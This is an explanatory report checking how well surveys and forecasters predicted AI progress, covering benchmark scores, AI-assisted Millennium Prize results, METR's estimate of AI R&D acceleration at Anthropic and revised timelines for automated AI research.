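Most of the survey forecasts that could be checked by late 2026 underestimated how fast AI would progress. The errors were small in programming but very large in mathematics.

A forecast that names a year can be proved too late as soon as the event happens, but it can be proved too early only after that year has passed. If a group expects something in 2040 and it happens in 2026, the mistake is obvious in 2026, whereas if the group expects it in 2028 and it happens in 2045, the mistake can't be counted until 2029. A tally made in 2026 will therefore include more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if forecasters have no bias in either direction. Questions that ask for a number on a set date, such as a test score at the end of 2026, avoid this problem.

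Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and the researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave theirs a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by its date, which should happen with nine out of ten such forecasts. Most of Michie's respondents in 1972 correctly expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

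### Milestones from the 2023 AI Impacts survey

The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey give a better test, because AI has since done several of them. VentureBeat reports that respondents expected two mathematics tasks to be 22 and 27 years away. The last two dates in the table are those numbers of years after 2023.

| Task | Even odds | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | By 2028 | Done |
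| Build a payment processing site | By 2028 | Probably done |
| Run a machine learning study and write it up | After 2033 | Partly done |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Done |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | Done |

Andrej Karpathy's agent, which edits training code and keeps the changes that work, already does more than the first task requires. The payment site is harder to judge. Understanding AI reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete tasks that would take a programmer 12 hours, but the margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours. One paper by Sakana's AI Scientist passed peer review at a workshop, but the third task requires work that a leading conference could accept. Researchers who gave AI even odds of doing the two programming tasks by 2028 seem to have been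 about right.

Researchers' forecasts were much further off in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for flowing fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In November, an AI-assisted proof settled another Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Researchers had given a 50% chance of a result like these by 2050.

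The predicted date had even moved further from the actual one. AI Impacts' fourth survey, from December 2024, reached more than 1,000 conference authors, and Todd puts their median for a problem of this kind at about 2054. A four-year shift could easily be noise, but the survey took place less than two years before the event and shows no sign that researchers expected it.

A respondent with a 50% date of 2050 hadn't ruled out 2026. If her probability followed the simple exponential curve from the section on combining forecasts, her chance for the first three years would have been

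1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

The order in which researchers expected things to happen is harder to defend than the 7% estimate, since events with a 7% chance do happen. The combined forecast for HLMI was 2047, three years before the date for a Millennium Prize Problem, even though HLMI by definition includes every task that people can do. Researchers as a group expected this task to come last, but AI did it while still unable to do many jobs that they had expected it to do earlier.

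### Test scores in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival that also asked participants to forecast AI test scores. The accuracy results came out in September 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that subject experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all three tests it names: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

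In late 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025.

The gain in ability was probably smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models had solved between them. With so few problems, a single lucky solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. But the forecasters knew which test would be used, and the score was still more than twice their median forecast. Todd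 gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, though this may refer to a different set of problems.

LEAP's forecasts about the length of software tasks were more accurate, at least at first. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, Anthropic's Mythos model raised the best result from 1.5 hours to just over 3, with more than seven months of the year left. Even if the best result took a full year to double, it would reach about 4.8 hours by the end of December.

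Forecasts on this measure can also be too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected about 6 hours for Mythos because Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities had tracked METR's results well until then. The measured figure was about half that.

### What LEAP expected on the Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine, and 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. The answer for both dates is now yes.

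LEAP scores forecasts by squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). An expert who gave 20% for 2030 gets (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The quarter of experts who gave at least 50% get 0.25 or lower, and the quarter who gave 10% or less get at least 0.81. The panel's optimists clearly did better on this question, but one event isn't enough to tell whether 20% was unreasonable at the time.

The solution's early date matters because a 20% chance spread evenly over the five and a half years to the end of 2030 leaves only about 5% for the period up to the autumn of 2026. Todd, who was on the panel and thought of himself as bullish, gave just 7% for a solution by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

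Some people did expect it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The table includes some of Todd's own forecasts, which he made in August 2025 when he joined LEAP.

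| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | Todd: 6 hours | On track in October, in his view |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
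| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, but AI reached roughly that level more than three years earlier. Three of his five forecasts had outcomes within the ranges he gave, and progress was faster than he predicted in the other two. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue from the most advanced AI for the end of 2026 may have been too high.

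He gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. The second is that he misread how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% is tempted to forecast a rise of just two more points.

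Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first reason. It fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. Forecasters who had projected the older trend would have underestimated progress on all three, so these misses largely share one cause, and ten of them are weaker evidence than ten separate mistakes would be.

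Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. They still did better than people with no stake in the outcome, which counts against dismissing their forecasts as salesmanship. When LEAP began in 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have been closer so far on the short-term questions, but it is too early to check their claims about superintelligence.

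Todd chose which forecasts to include, which weakens the comparison. He had argued publicly in March 2025 that AI might match people by 2030, and someone with the opposite view could have picked other questions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Forecasts about automated AI research are harder to check because AI companies hold most of the evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has mostly had to rely on what those companies report about themselves. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

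A METR team equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

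The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

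EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some employees said AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls little weight because respondents answered without much thought. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

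METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's reading of it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

A doubling of progress would mean a far larger gain for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in steps:

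1. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the work alone helps only by its square root, so the work has to go four to nine times as fast.
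3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten.

Ten is close to the 12 from the staff polls, though Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

The weak link in this argument is the assumption that only the researchers' work sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to *train* models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to buy them more power for *experiments* too. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

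(researchers' work)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45.

If both grow by the same factor, the work accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. His objection doesn't affect the doubling, but if he is right, further acceleration depends more on how many chips a company can get.

Hardly anyone outside the companies had expected such a large speed-up so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The 2025 pilot study of compressed progress asked about a threefold speed-up before 2029, so a twofold one doesn't show whether its forecasts were right, but it makes the 8% chance that superforecasters gave look low.

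### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

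The forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed their minds within days of METR's report. They all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In 2023, conference authors had estimated that the AI researcher's job would be automated sometime between 2047 and 2116.

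The group reads METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). When they projected this forward, simple trend lines gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their own computer model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched 1.7, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Even the most aggressive version of the same model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. An error this large may mean the model has faults that filtering its runs won't remove. The new date also depends on an uncertain estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. If the true figure were 1.3 times, which METR considers quite possible, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

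Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, considers the findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). AI has so far sped up research without running short of computing power, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later.

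### Whether tests run ahead of real work

Nearly all of these misses concern tests, which suit AI because they consist of clearly stated problems with checkable answers, the kind AI developers can train on. Most jobs are messier. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, even though AI's scores on programming tests were rising fast at the time.

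METR later ran another study and thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. It couldn't tell how much faster, partly because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. METR is similarly cautious about its Anthropic estimate, because faster gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to broader work.

The objection explains a good deal. It fits the small effect on employment, and it means that a forecaster who was wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro may still be right about programmers' jobs. But it doesn't explain all the misses. The Riemann hypothesis had no answer key, and forecasts were also too low for revenue, which comes from customers who pay for AI because it is useful to them. A proof can still be checked, as a test answer can, so the main uncertainty is about work whose results are hard to judge.

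### What short-term errors say about long-term dates

A forecaster who underestimated progress by 2026 will not necessarily underestimate progress by 2047. Suppose she expects HLMI in 2047 and finds in 2026 that AI is two years ahead of her schedule. If reasoning models gave AI a one-time boost, her date should move to 2045. If AI will keep advancing at twice the speed she assumed, the remaining 21 years shrink to ten and a half, and her date should move to about 2037. If progress keeps getting faster, the date should be earlier still. Her errors in the first year or two would look much the same in all three cases.

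The date of HLMI also depends on the last task that machines learn to do. A researcher could be wrong by 24 years about mathematics and still right about HLMI if machines can't repair old plumbing cheaply until 2047. Scores on mathematics and programming tests are little help in predicting when machines will do such repairs. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence leaves out physical work, so the mathematics results cast more doubt on its median date of 2050.

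However, the errors in forecasts from 2022, 2023 and 2025 went in the same direction, with progress coming earlier than predicted. Long-term forecasts usually can't be checked for decades, but the 2050 date for a Millennium Prize Problem proved wrong within three years. Researchers misjudged which tasks were hard for AI, and a date for HLMI depends on that same judgment. It seems reasonable to move the surveys' long-term dates earlier, but the record so far doesn't show by how much.

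The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more by identifying the panelists who were most accurate on short-term questions and looking at their beliefs about other subjects. After two years of unusually fast progress, the most accurate panelists will include both people with real insight and people who always expect fast progress, and it would take a slower year to tell them apart.
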